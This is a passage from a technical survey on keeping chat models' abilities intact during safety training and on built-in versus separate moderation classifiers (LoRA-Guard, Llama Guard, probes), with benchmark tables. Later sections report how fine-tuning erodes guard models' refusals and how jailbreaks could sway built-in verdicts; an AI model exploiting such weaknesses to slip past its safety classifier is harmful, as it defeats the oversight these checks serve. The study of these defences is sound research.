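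These models had no chat training, and the loss on pre-training text doesn't measure refusals or tone. A chat model learned those later, from conversations, so a developer should probably replay conversations. The percentage may also be misleading in a short run. Self-Guard's training processed about 16,000 examples, counting repeats, so 1% would be about 160 conversations.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported less favourable results for replay in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained a chat model with 3 billion weights to be helpful and harmless, using a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Even when they replayed up to four times as much pre-training text as new data, replay did worse than weight averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suspect that it covered too little of the pre-training data, about 0.01%. But if Bethune and colleagues kept the pre-training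 batch size, their 1% replay covered about as little for their largest model, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also measured different things, and replay can do worse than averaging and still reduce forgetting.

With a small replay set, the choice of examples matters. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* studied the reverse problem, keeping a model safe while training it on general instructions. The average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.48 with 150 randomly chosen safety examples and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly over the kinds of harm. The advantage almost disappeared at 1,000 examples. A developer protecting ordinary conversation could likewise spread a small replay set over topics, languages and lengths.

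### Penalties on moving the weights

Elastic weight consolidation lets unimportant weights move freely and holds important ones near their original values. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) gives the loss as

*L* = *L*ₙₑᵥᵥ + (λ/2) Σ *Fᵢ*(*θᵢ* − *θᵢ**)²,

where *L*ₙₑᵥᵥ is the loss on the new task, *θᵢ** is the original value of weight *i*, *Fᵢ* is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate *Fᵢ*, the developer runs old data through the original model and averages the square of ∂ log *p*(*y* | *x*)/∂*θᵢ*. The result is large if a small change in the weight would greatly alter the probability of the old answers.

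If *F* correctly measures the curvature of the chat loss in the earlier two-weight model (4 and 0.1) and λ is 50, training settles at weight changes of 0.005 and 0.2. The gain is 0.205, about the same as from moving both weights by 0.1, but the chat loss rises by 0.002 instead of 0.02.

The penalty needs a copy of the original weights and an importance value for each one, which together take up 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at 16-bit precision. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids the separate importance calculation by reusing the squared gradients that the training software already tracks. On image classification, this method worked slightly better than the standard estimate, and both worked much better than treating all weights as equally important. Downloadable chat models usually don't include those squared gradients.

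The importance estimate protects only the behaviors that the old data exercise. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) bases the estimate on MMLU questions, which suits its goal of preserving domain knowledge, but exam questions give little information about which weights control refusals or tone. The estimate also treats each weight separately, so it misses damage that comes from changing several together.

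Most of the relevant tests measure whether the penalty preserves safety during later training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts the penalty for that purpose. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the penalty gave an attack success rate of 17.4%, but it made Llama 3.1 less safe, with a rate of 40.2%. The penalty therefore does not reliably preserve even the behaviour that the developer set out to protect.

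### Penalties on changing the answers

A KL penalty lets the weights move but discourages changes in the model's predictions. The developer runs the original model and the model in training on the same text and adds their divergence to the loss:

*L* = *L*ₛₐfₑₜᵧ + β Σ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)].

The sum runs over all possible tokens *t* at every protected position in the text. As before, *p* is the original model's probability and *q* is the trained model's, and β sets the strength.

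The choice of text for the KL penalty matters a great deal. Xhonneux and colleagues applied their main penalty to harmless conversations. In reinforcement learning, developers usually apply it to answers to the new task's prompts. In safety training, those prompts are harmful requests, so the penalty keeps the model close to the unsafe answers that the training is meant to remove.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this conflict. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty made the models safe but considerably less capable. Adding the penalty preserved their abilities but made them much less safe, and it lengthened each training step by about a third, from 81 to 108 seconds for Llama 3.

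*Retaining by Doing* found that such a penalty did little to prevent forgetting. Reinforcement learning without it preserved old abilities about as well, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. Both results concern penalties on the new task's prompts, so they are weak evidence against a penalty on ordinary conversations.

### Training on the model's own answers

A developer can have the model answer each prompt, then train it only on the good answers. RL's Razor suggests that this should cause less forgetting than training it to imitate another model.

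*Retaining by Doing* shows that forgetting depends on when the model writes the answers it trains on. Qwen 2.5 models still forgot a lot when they wrote all the answers before training began. When they wrote new answers before each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing and learned the new task about as well as they did from a larger model's answers. This requires generating and checking answers again for every pass.

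Imitating a larger model did far more damage. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gained 11.1 percentage points on MMLU by learning from a 70-billion-weight Llama's answers, but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks, including two safety tests. With reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers, it gained 14.6 points with no average loss on the other tasks.

The learning rate accounts for some of the forgetting. The default for training on the model's own answers was 10⁻⁴, ten times Self-Guard's starting rate. Reducing it to 10⁻⁵ caused less forgetting, but the model underperformed on the new task, even with more passes over the data. A tag should be easier to learn than a new set of exam answers, so a low rate may hinder learning it less.

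### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight averaging takes place after training. If θ₀ is the list of original weights and θ₁ the list after safety training, the developer uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

with α between 0 and 1. This takes minutes and no extra training, and the developer can try several values of α.

By the curvature formula, an α of 0.5 should keep about half the safety gain but only a quarter of the forgetting.

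Lin and colleagues found that averaging gave a better compromise than almost every alternative they tried, including early stopping, adapters and penalties on moving the weights. They recommend an α of 0.2, which reduced forgetting without lowering the reward for helpful and harmless answers. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the general scores, so they developed a version with a different α for each third of the model. On Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights, this version raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and the share of answers preferred to GPT-4's from 8.1% to 9.3%.

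*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) combines replay with a related method that repeatedly takes several ordinary training steps, then keeps only part of the resulting change to the weights. With this combination, the model learned new text better and retained more old knowledge, with negligible extra computation.

Averaging could make a safety tag disappear. Suppose the original model gives the tag a probability of one in a million at the end of an answer, the trained model gives it 99.9%, and the log-odds move in a straight line between them. At an α of 0.2, the averaged model would write the tag about once in 16,000 answers. It would need an α of about 0.67 to write the tag half the time. An instruction to add the tag would raise the starting probability, but a developer still can't assume a ratio that worked for helpfulness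 will preserve the tag.

### Keeping updates away from ordinary text

Niu and colleagues' method, null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO), changes the weight updates themselves. In the earlier example, training on a phishing guide changed a recipe's output in proportion to *k*₁ · *k*₂, the dot product of their input vectors. NSPO replaces *k*₁ with *Pk*₁, where the matrix *P* removes the directions that ordinary text uses. This makes the dot product *Pk*₁ · *k*₂ zero, so the recipe's output doesn't change.

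The developer builds *P* separately for each weight matrix, before training:

1. Run 1,000 general examples through the original model and record the input vectors that reach the matrix, as the columns of *K*. Niu and colleagues mixed common sense, mathematics and programming.
2. Find the eigenvectors of *KK*ᵀ. These are directions in the input, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the examples use that direction.
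3. Keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005. With these as the columns of *U*, the projection is *P* = *UU*ᵀ.
4. During training, multiply each gradient for the matrix by *P*.

Suppose the recipe's vector is (1, 0) and the phishing guide's is (0.8, 0.6). The projection removes the first coordinate of the phishing guide's vector and leaves (0, 0.6). The update now moves the phishing guide's output only 36% as far as before, so the model learns more slowly, but the recipe's output doesn't move. A poem that was missing from the general examples, with vector (0.6, 0.8), still moves half as far as without the projection.

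Niu and colleagues trained chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 on 11,000 examples, rewarding answers that Llama Guard classified as safe. On HarmBench, the attack success rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen. MMLU scores changed by less than 0.2 points. Each training step took 5% to 8% longer with the projection than in reinforcement learning with no protection.

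The largest loss was on AlpacaEval, the only one of the study's seven general benchmarks that tests open-ended answers. Llama's score fell from 96.2% to 93.2%, while Qwen's hardly changed. None of the study's main benchmarks tests over-refusal, which is a serious gap because rewarding safety alone encourages refusals.

Niu and colleagues say they prove that the method preserves the model's core abilities. The proof covers only the recorded inputs, and only if *P* removes every direction they use. Real eigenvalues are rarely zero, so the cut-off leaves a little of the ordinary text unprotected, and small errors in one layer can carry into the next. A higher cut-off lets the safety training use more directions but protects less of the ordinary text. Increasing the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 had the opposite effect, preserving ability better but making the models less safe.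 Examples from a single subject protected general ability less well than the mixture did.

To write [harmless] after a recipe, a tag-writing model has to change what it does at the end of an ordinary answer. If the general examples include the ends of ordinary answers, the projection will hinder that change. The developer could leave those positions out of *K*, or train only the [harmful] tag and treat its absence as a sign of safety. The second choice is riskier because the filter would then deliver any harmful answer that the model failed to tag.

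### Removing the slope of the general loss

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects updates using much less information than NSPO. NSPO estimates many directions for every weight matrix, while this method treats all the weights as one vector and removes only two directions from the update.

Every few updates, the developer calculates the slope of the loss on about 200 examples of helpful answers and, separately, on about 200 examples that test truthfulness. The software turns these slopes into two perpendicular vectors of length one, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and removes both from the safety gradient *g*:

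*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *u*₁)*u*₁ − (*g* · *u*₂)*u*₂.

An update along *g*′ leaves both general losses unchanged if the step is small enough. It does not directly address curvature, which causes most of the damage when the slope is close to zero, so the method's success is a little surprising.

Frequent re-estimation may explain it. In the two-weight model, the slope is zero at the original weights, so there is no direction to remove. After both weights have moved by 0.1, the slope reflects the curvature. It is (0.4, 0.01), almost entirely along the weight where the chat loss curves steeply. Removing that direction from a safety gradient of (1, 1) leaves about (−0.02, 0.97), so the next step changes almost only the weight where the loss curves gently.

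Sun and colleagues' results fit this account. Qwen 2.5's score on SimpleQA, a difficult test of short factual answers, fell from 3.3% to 1.6% after safety training with DPO. With the slopes re-estimated every five updates, the score after training was 3.4%. Estimating them only once, at the start, gave 1.5%, no better than with no protection.

The choice of general examples also mattered. The model scored 1.9% on SimpleQA with only the helpfulness slope and 3.2% with only the truthfulness slope. However, with only the truthfulness slope, it followed instructions less well than with both. A developer who wants to protect tone would need examples whose loss rises when the tone changes, but Sun and colleagues did not test such examples.

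They also compared their projection with replay and weight averaging, so this is the most useful direct comparison of the remedies. They trained each model on 10,000 safety examples, and for replay, they added 10,000 general examples from a public dataset. In the table, StrongReject measures safety on harmful requests, and IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. Higher is better in every column.

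| Supervised safety training | Qwen 2.5: StrongReject | Qwen 2.5: IFEval | Llama 3.1: StrongReject | Llama 3.1: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.8% | 64.3% | 56.6% | 67.3% |
| No protection | 90.5% | 57.3% | 97.3% | 57.1% |
| Replay | 70.4% | 53.4% | 71.4% | 58.6% |
| Weight averaging | 66.7% | 61.7% | 77.3% | 64.0% |
| Projection | 87.4% | 63.0% | 94.8% | 60.3% |

Projection was clearly the best choice for Qwen. For Llama, it recovered only 3 of the 10 points lost on IFEval, while averaging recovered 7 but lost much of the safety. Replay did badly on both measures, perhaps because its general answers came from other models. It was also the slowest, taking 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes for projection and 1 hour 49 minutes for unprotected training.

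Sun and colleagues report an average gain across ten benchmarks. In this experiment, projection raised that average from 33.9% to 39.1% for Qwen. The average is of relative changes, so benchmarks with low scores can dominate it. SimpleQA, which rose from 0.8% to 3.6%, accounts for more than the whole increase in the average. On AdvGLUE, a test with deliberately misleading wording, Qwen lost 8 points and projection recovered almost none of them. The individual scores still support the method, but less strongly than the average suggests.

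### A recipe for a model that writes tags

The recipe below is inferred from these results, and no study has tested it as a whole. It is for developers who want a finished chat model to end each answer with a tag and otherwise converse as before.

1. Collect prompts that are mostly ordinary requests, spread over many topics and languages. Add harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.
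2. Have the original model answer them. Have people or a guard model judge each answer, and attach the correct tag.
3. Add harmful answers from another source, since the original model will refuse many of the harmful requests. Tag these [harmful].
4. Train all the weights at a low learning rate, using the loss below, and stop when the tags on held-out conversations stop improving.
5. Before each further pass, have the current model write new answers to the prompts from step 1, and label them as before.

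For a prompt *x*, an answer *a* of *n* tokens and its tag, the loss is

*L* = −log *q*(tag | *x*, *a*) + β Σ KL(*pᵢ* ‖ *qᵢ*), summed over *i* = 1, …, *n*.

KL(*pᵢ* ‖ *qᵢ*) is the divergence between the original and trained models' predictions at token *i* of the answer. The penalty does not apply to the tag, because the original model would have ended its answer there. The developer also has to train the model to stop after the tag.

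The KL term preserves wordings that the original model could have used but didn't, which imitating its answers would not do. Unlike Self-Guard's loss, it also allows the training data to include harmful answers without teaching the model to write them. For example, the model learns to predict the tag that follows a phishing guide, while the KL term keeps its predictions within the guide close to the original's. If the original would have refused at the first word, the term preserves that refusal.

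The developer should sum the divergence over the answer's tokens or, if averaging it, use a much larger β. When β is 1, a mild rewrite with a divergence of 0.07 per token adds 14 to the loss over a 200-token answer. With averaging, the same rewrite adds only 0.07, which a small gain in tag accuracy could outweigh.

The closest tested method is the red flag loss of Xhonneux and colleagues, also described in another version of their work, *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025). However, they trained an adapter, took their harmless answers from Alpaca and flagged only harmful text. Their good results make the recipe plausible but don't show that it works when every weight can change.

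The most demanding steps are writing and labelling new answers for each pass and running the original model alongside the one in training. Saving the original model's predictions in advance would be awkward because they would fill about 500 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, assuming 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each and a vocabulary of 128,000.

The penalty still protects only the kinds of conversation in the data, and it preserves the original model's faults along with its strengths. Self-Guard halved LLaMA-2-Chat's needless refusals, but this recipe would push the model to keep them. A developer who wants fewer refusals would have to replace them with better answers and train on the text of those answers, accepting some of the drift that the recipe is meant to prevent.

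## What changes if moderation is added as separate parameters?

If a developer puts the harm judgement in new parameters and freezes the old ones, the chat model cannot forget anything, whereas replay, penalties and projections only reduce forgetting. But separate parameters need more memory, computation or both. They also protect only the chat model, so later training can still ruin the classifier.

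### LoRA-Guard's two paths

Elesedy and colleagues divide a chat model into three parts. An embedding φ turns each token into a vector, a feature map *f* processes the vectors, and an output layer *c* turns the result into a score for every possible next token. Nearly all the weights are in *f*. To continue a text *x*, the model calculates

*c*(*f*(φ(*x*))).

To check the text for harm, LoRA-Guard calculates

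*g*(*f*′(φ(*x*))),

where *f*′ is *f* with the LoRA adapters switched on and *g* is a new output layer. This layer has one output for safe or unsafe and 14 for particular kinds of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse. The text can be a prompt, an answer or both together.

The adapters change only the matrices that produce queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. Each adapter has two thin matrices, one of which starts at zero, so *f*′ is identical to *f* at first and gradually diverges from it during training.

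Elesedy and colleagues trained the adapters and *g* on 24,672 prompts and answers from BeaverTails. The loss gives equal weight to the two kinds of output:

*L* = ½*L*₁ + ½*L*₂.

*L*₁ covers the safe-or-unsafe output, and *L*₂ covers the 14 kinds of harm. Because some kinds are rare, the loss gives harmful examples more weight when they are scarce.

Thirty passes through the data in batches of 32 make about 23,000 updates, compared with roughly 500 for Self-Guard. Elesedy and colleagues kept the best version from each run and found that far fewer passes were enough. With full fine-tuning, 23,000 updates would seriously endanger the chat model's other abilities. A developer who trains only adapters could use millions of labels and still recover the original chat model exactly by switching the adapters off.

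The chat model also keeps its refusals. Unlike Self-Guard, LoRA-Guard therefore leaves the original safety training in place if someone removes the filter.

### How well the adapters detect harm

On 3,021 test items from BeaverTails, LoRA-Guard caught far more harmful content than Meta's Llama Guard 3 but also raised more false alarms:

| Classifier | Added parameters | Harmful items caught | False positive rate | AUPRC |
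|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3 million | 85% | 16% | 0.94 |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9 million | 82% | 11% | 0.95 |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 million | 88% | 15% | 0.95 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 1 billion | 49% | 3% | 0.88 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 8 billion | 52% | 3% | 0.89 |

The last column, AUPRC, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 1.

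LoRA-Guard had an advantage in this test because it had trained on BeaverTails labels and Llama Guard 3 had not. A fairer comparison is with a version of Meta's earlier Llama Guard 2 that was fully fine-tuned on BeaverTails. That version had an F1 score of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 10%, while LoRA-Guard on the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 15%. The adapters performed about as well as a fully fine-tuned guard model with 800 times as many added parameters.

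LoRA-Guard did much worse on prompts from another source. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the 8-billion-parameter version had a false positive rate of 51%, compared with 17% for Llama Guard 3 of the same size. Elesedy and colleagues suggest that BeaverTails has a low threshold for labeling content unsafe, and that training on other data might help. Raising LoRA-Guard's classification threshold would also reduce false positives, but LoRA-Guard was worse at ranking the prompts too, with an AUPRC of 0.86 against 0.94 for Llama Guard 3.

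The published figures for this test don't quite fit together. If *P* is precision, *R* recall, *F* the false positive rate and π the share of test items that are harmful, then

π/(1 − π) = [*P*/(1 − *P*)] × (*F*/*R*).

LoRA-Guard's precision of 0.83, recall of 0.56 and false positive rate of 0.51 imply that 82% of the items are harmful. The figures for Llama Guard 3 imply 61%, although both models should have been tested on the same items. Missing labels may explain the difference. The first version of the paper counted an item with missing labels as harmful, while the second dropped such items unless another label marked them as harmful. If LoRA-Guard's scores were still based on the old rule, its recall would be too low, but the false positive rates would still be comparable, because both rules give the same set of harmless items.

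LoRA-Guard's performance depends heavily on its training data. In the first version, Elesedy and colleagues trained it on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chat model, and reached an AUPRC of 0.90 on that dataset with Llama 3. In the second version, they trained it on BeaverTails, and the best AUPRC on ToxicChat was 0.40. The chat models also differed, but a drop this large probably comes mostly from the data. A built-in classifier trained on the same labels would presumably have the same weakness.

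### What a whole guard model adds

A guard model is more flexible than LoRA-Guard because it is a complete, separate model with its own ability to follow instructions. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built one from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its input contains a numbered list of forbidden content categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chat model's. The first word of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as a score. If the word is "unsafe", a second line lists the numbers of the violated categories.

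Inan and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on the list of categories, so they varied the list during training. In some examples they removed categories that the conversation did not violate. In others they removed the violated categories and changed the correct verdict to "safe". An operator can therefore edit the list without retraining the model. A bank could permit financial advice that a children's learning app forbids. LoRA-Guard has fixed categories and must be retrained to change them, although Elesedy and colleagues think its adapters could also learn to follow a list.

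Llama Guard's training was as light as Self-Guard's. Inan and colleagues' in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and answers, and the model was trained on three quarters of them for 500 updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Llama Guard may have lost some of Llama 2's knowledge, but this hardly matters because people use it only for moderation.

### Memory

Storing a parameter at the usual 16-bit precision takes two bytes. For a chat model with 8 billion weights, which itself takes up 16 gigabytes, the extra memory comes to:

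| Design | Added parameters | Added memory |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safety classifier | None | None |
| LoRA-Guard adapters | 10 million | 20 megabytes |
| Llama Guard 3, small version | 1 billion | 2 gigabytes |
| Llama Guard 3, large version | 8 billion | 16 gigabytes |

The large guard model doubles the memory, while the adapters add about 0.1%, or 20 megabytes. A built-in classifier avoids that addition, but 20 megabytes is a small amount even on a phone. Memory is therefore a good reason to avoid a large guard model, but it matters little when choosing between a built-in classifier and an adapter.

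Saving computation is a better reason to use a built-in classifier. It writes its tag immediately after the answer, but LoRA-Guard has to process the whole conversation a second time.

### Why the adapters have to read the conversation again

As a chat model reads and writes, the software saves the keys and values for each token at each layer. The values are the vectors that carry information from one token to another. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire conversation for every new token.

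LoRA-Guard can't reuse the chat model's cached keys and values. Its adapters change the queries and keys in the first layer, which changes that layer's output and therefore the input to the second layer. From the second layer on, the values differ too, even though the adapters don't change the value matrices. The guarding path has to recompute everything from the first token.

Processing a token takes about two operations per weight. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, an 8-billion-weight model therefore needs about 19 trillion operations to process the conversation again. A five-token tag needs about 80 billion, less than 0.5% of that.

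The difference in delay is much smaller, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. Suppose a graphics card performs 300 trillion operations and moves 2 trillion bytes per second. At full efficiency, reading the 1,200 tokens takes about 64 milliseconds. Writing a token takes at least 8 milliseconds, since the card fetches all 16 gigabytes of weights each time, so the five-token tag takes about 40 milliseconds. For a conversation ten times as long, the second reading would take at least 640 milliseconds, and the tag would still take about 40. These are estimates, and neither version of the LoRA-Guard paper measures the delay.

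In a long conversation, the software could keep a second cache for the guarding path and process only the new messages each time. But the cache for this model takes about 0.13 megabytes per token. At 1,200 tokens, that is 157 megabytes, nearly eight times the size of the adapters.

A small separate guard model can require less computation than LoRA-Guard. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 needs about an eighth as many operations to read the conversation as an 8-billion-parameter chat model with LoRA-Guard's adapters on. A developer with two gigabytes of memory to spare might prefer the separate model.

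### Switching the adapters on later

Activated LoRA avoids the second reading by leaving the adapters off until the conversation is over. The software then adds a short instruction, such as a request for a harm verdict, and switches the adapters on only for those tokens. The adapted model reuses the keys and values the original model already saved. If the instruction is ten tokens long, the model processes only ten tokens for the check instead of 1,210.

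The adapters must be trained to work this way, because the saved keys come from the original weights. They also have less influence on the judgement than LoRA-Guard's adapters, which can change how the model processes each word of a phishing guide. Activated adapters can only change how the last few tokens use the original model's representation of the guide. Elesedy and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

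As with LoRA-Guard, the conversation runs entirely on the original weights. The software needs to remove the instruction and verdict from the cache before the user's next message, or they could influence later answers.

### Reading harm from the original features

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal features as input. It adds even less computation than activated LoRA, because the model has already calculated those features while writing its answer.

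Elesedy and colleagues in effect tested a probe when they trained LoRA-Guard's output layer without any adapters. On Llama 3.1 it had about 57,000 parameters, which take up roughly 0.1 megabytes. The table compares it with LLM Self Defense, the plain question they put to the same model, and with the full LoRA-Guard:

| Method, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights | Harmful items caught | False positive rate | AUPRC |
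|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in words | 77% | 71% | Not available |
| Output layer alone | 91% | 30% | 0.93 |
| Output layer and adapters | 88% | 15% | 0.95 |

The model's features contained most of the information needed to recognise harm, even though the verdicts it generated were nearly useless. The same gap between features and output may explain why Vicuna needed so few examples to learn Self-Guard's tags.

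The adapters halved the false positive rate but caught slightly fewer harmful items, so part of the change amounts to a higher threshold for flagging content. The AUPRC figures suggest the real improvement was modest. For a developer mainly concerned with cost, the output layer alone may be good enough.

Alpaca, an older and smaller model, wrote the BeaverTails answers, so the probe judged text that the chat model was reading rather than writing. In use, the probe would judge the chat model's own output, perhaps written under the influence of a jailbreak, and its accuracy could be different.

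A developer can also use a probe to select conversations for a second check. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 answers are harmful and the probe performs as it did on BeaverTails. It would flag 91 harmful answers and 2,970 harmless ones. The adapters or a guard model would then check only those 3,061 conversations, which avoids about 70% of the extra processing. The second check could clear many of the false alarms, but it would not cover the nine harmful answers that the probe missed. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more of them but send more conversations to the second check.

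### Do adapters classify as well as full fine-tuning?

A developer might accept some forgetting if changing every weight produced a much better classifier. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence, comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on labelling prompts as safe or unsafe. Most of the team works at Fiddler AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

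They used two models of 400 million weights, pretrained on the same text. One is a decoder, which reads from left to right and can write, like a chat model. The other is an encoder, which uses the words on both sides of each token and is suited to classification. They then trained both on 29,095 prompts, updating 8 million adapter parameters with LoRA and 396 million weights with full fine-tuning. In most cases they repeated this training 15 times with different random seeds.

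The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on unsafe prompts and its accuracy on safe prompts. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label | Conventional | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Encoder, label | Tuned for each method | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Decoder, label from an output layer | Conventional | 78.0% | 80.8% |
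| Decoder, label as a word | Conventional | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Decoder, word followed by a reason | Conventional | 82.7% | 82.6% |

At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning outperformed LoRA by 2 to 3 points. Alderete and colleagues then tried six rates for each method on the encoder and chose the best using separate data. Both methods did best at a quarter of the conventional rate, but the lower rate helped LoRA far more, and the lead disappeared. The difference was well within the 2-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

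They didn't run this search for the decoder, the kind of model that chat systems use. Halving the rate for the LoRA decoder that writes its label as a word raised its score by 1.7 points, more than half of the gap. So tuning may close the decoder's gap as well, but nobody has shown that it does.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on reasoning models, using a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both. On Alderete and colleagues' encoder, that was the best rate for LoRA but ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The models and tasks were very different, but this result strengthens the suspicion that the shared rate gave LoRA an advantage in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's comparison.

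Alderete and colleagues measured only how well the models classified prompts. Neither model was a chat model, so the study can't show how much conversational ability either method preserves. It does weaken one possible argument for a built-in classifier, that a good classifier needs access to every weight.

### Writing a reason after the label

The last row of the table shows another way to improve an adapter. Training the decoder to follow its label with a one-sentence reason raised LoRA's score by 4 points and full fine-tuning's by 1.3. The reason comes too late to affect the label, so it must help by changing what the model learns during training. Once the model is in use, the software can stop it after the label.

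To find out why adding reasons helped, Alderete and colleagues replaced them with either one fixed sentence or reasons written for other prompts with the same label. LoRA scored 78.2% with the fixed sentence, slightly below its score with no reasons, and 81.1% with the reasons from other prompts. The content of a reason evidently matters, and part of the gain comes from its fit to the particular prompt. Some of the 4-point gain may be due to the poor learning rate for the version without reasons.

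When a classifier is built into a chat model, each written reason for a moderation decision in the training data also trains the chat model to produce similar text. A developer who trains separate adapters for moderation can use reasons of any length without making the model worse at conversation.

### Small guards and unfamiliar prompts

Alderete and colleagues' small classifiers did much worse on prompts unlike their training data. They flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench as unsafe. Ministral 3, a chat model with 8 billion weights, flagged only 2% to 3% when the researchers just prompted it to classify them, and it caught about 94% of the toxic ones. It was also 8 to 23 points more accurate than the small classifiers on a set of artificial jailbreaks, but slightly worse on prompts like their training data.

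Asking Ministral worked far better than asking Llama 3.1 did for Elesedy and colleagues. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the test items differ and Ministral judged prompts alone rather than prompts with answers. But a developer with a recent chat model should probably try asking it to moderate before training anything. If the question comes at the end of the conversation, the software can also reuse the cache, though a jailbreak earlier in the conversation might then influence the verdict.

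The separate 400-million-weight models need 0.8 gigabytes each and process text quickly. Training the LoRA decoder with reasons reduced its false-alarm rate on OR-Bench from 66% to 29%, which is still more than ten times Ministral's rate.

### Later training of the chat model

Developers usually modify the chat models they use. For example, a shop might fine-tune a general model that has a safety classifier on conversations with its customers. The effect on the classifier depends on whether its parameters are separate from the chat model's.

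A built-in classifier is directly exposed to forgetting. Ung and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to label toxic statements, then found that training it on question sets made it worse at this task. Accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims with all three question sets, and after the yes-or-no questions it fell 10 points more for this group than on average. A company that checked only the average would not notice that its model had become especially unreliable about one group of customers.

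The damage took little training to repair. Training again on a random 5% of the toxicity examples, about 113 of them, nearly restored the original accuracy and only slightly reduced performance on the questions. Using all the examples for only five updates had a similar effect. A lower learning rate for the later training also reduced the loss of accuracy. However, the shop would need some of the original safety data to retrain the model, and companies that publish models don't always publish their data.

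LoRA-Guard freezes *W*, which protects the chat model from the guard's training but doesn't protect the guard from later changes to the chat model. If the shop replaces *W* with *W*′, the guarding path combines *W*′ with adapters trained to correct *W*. The mismatch may be harmless if the change is small, but the classifier needs new tests and perhaps new training. A probe has the same problem because its input features have changed.

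The shop can avoid this by fine-tuning with an adapter of its own. Let *S* be the change for customer service and *G* the change for guarding:

- To talk to customers, the model uses *W* + *S*.
- To check a conversation, it uses *W* + *G*.

Neither change affects the other, and both take up only a few megabytes. But this works only if the guarding path processes the conversation again. Activated LoRA would instead reuse keys and values computed with *W* + *S*, and a probe would use features computed with the same weights. These designs save computation by using the chat model's internal state, so they are sensitive to anything that alters it.

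A separate guard model doesn't depend on that state. The shop can replace its chat model and keep the guard, although the new model may write harmful answers of a kind the guard wasn't trained on.

### Later training of the guard

Guard models can forget as well if someone trains them further. In 2026, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. This took about 190 updates with LoRA adapters. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched the replies for words that signal a refusal:

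| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion | 85% | 0% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 35% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 5% | 15% |

Hossain and colleagues argue that Granite Guardian collapsed because a specialised classifier concentrates the distinction between harmful and harmless text in a few internal directions, so a small change can destroy it. In the model's last layer, the average features for harmful and harmless prompts were clearly separated before the fine-tuning and almost identical afterwards.

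This evidence is weak for several reasons. With only 20 prompts, one reply changes the refusal rate by 5 points. Refusals are also an odd measure, because a guard model's job is to label text. Before any fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 refused only one of the 20 prompts, and the keyword search classed 90% of its replies as ambiguous, which might well include correct replies of "unsafe". Granite Guardian's results after fine-tuning are also suspiciously extreme, with zeros on nearly every measure of its internal features. A technical fault in the training could have the same effect as forgetting, and the paper gives no results from repeated runs.

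Hossain and colleagues have better evidence about WildGuard. On prompts from four standard sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the fine-tuning, with Llama Guard 3 judging the replies. This still measures how WildGuard answers requests, not how accurately it labels them.

They also propose a remedy, which resembles the penalties for preserving a chat model. It first finds the internal directions that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then penalises the model in training for moving its features along those directions:

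penalty = Σ ‖*F* ⊙ *U*ᵀ(*h* − *h*₀)‖².

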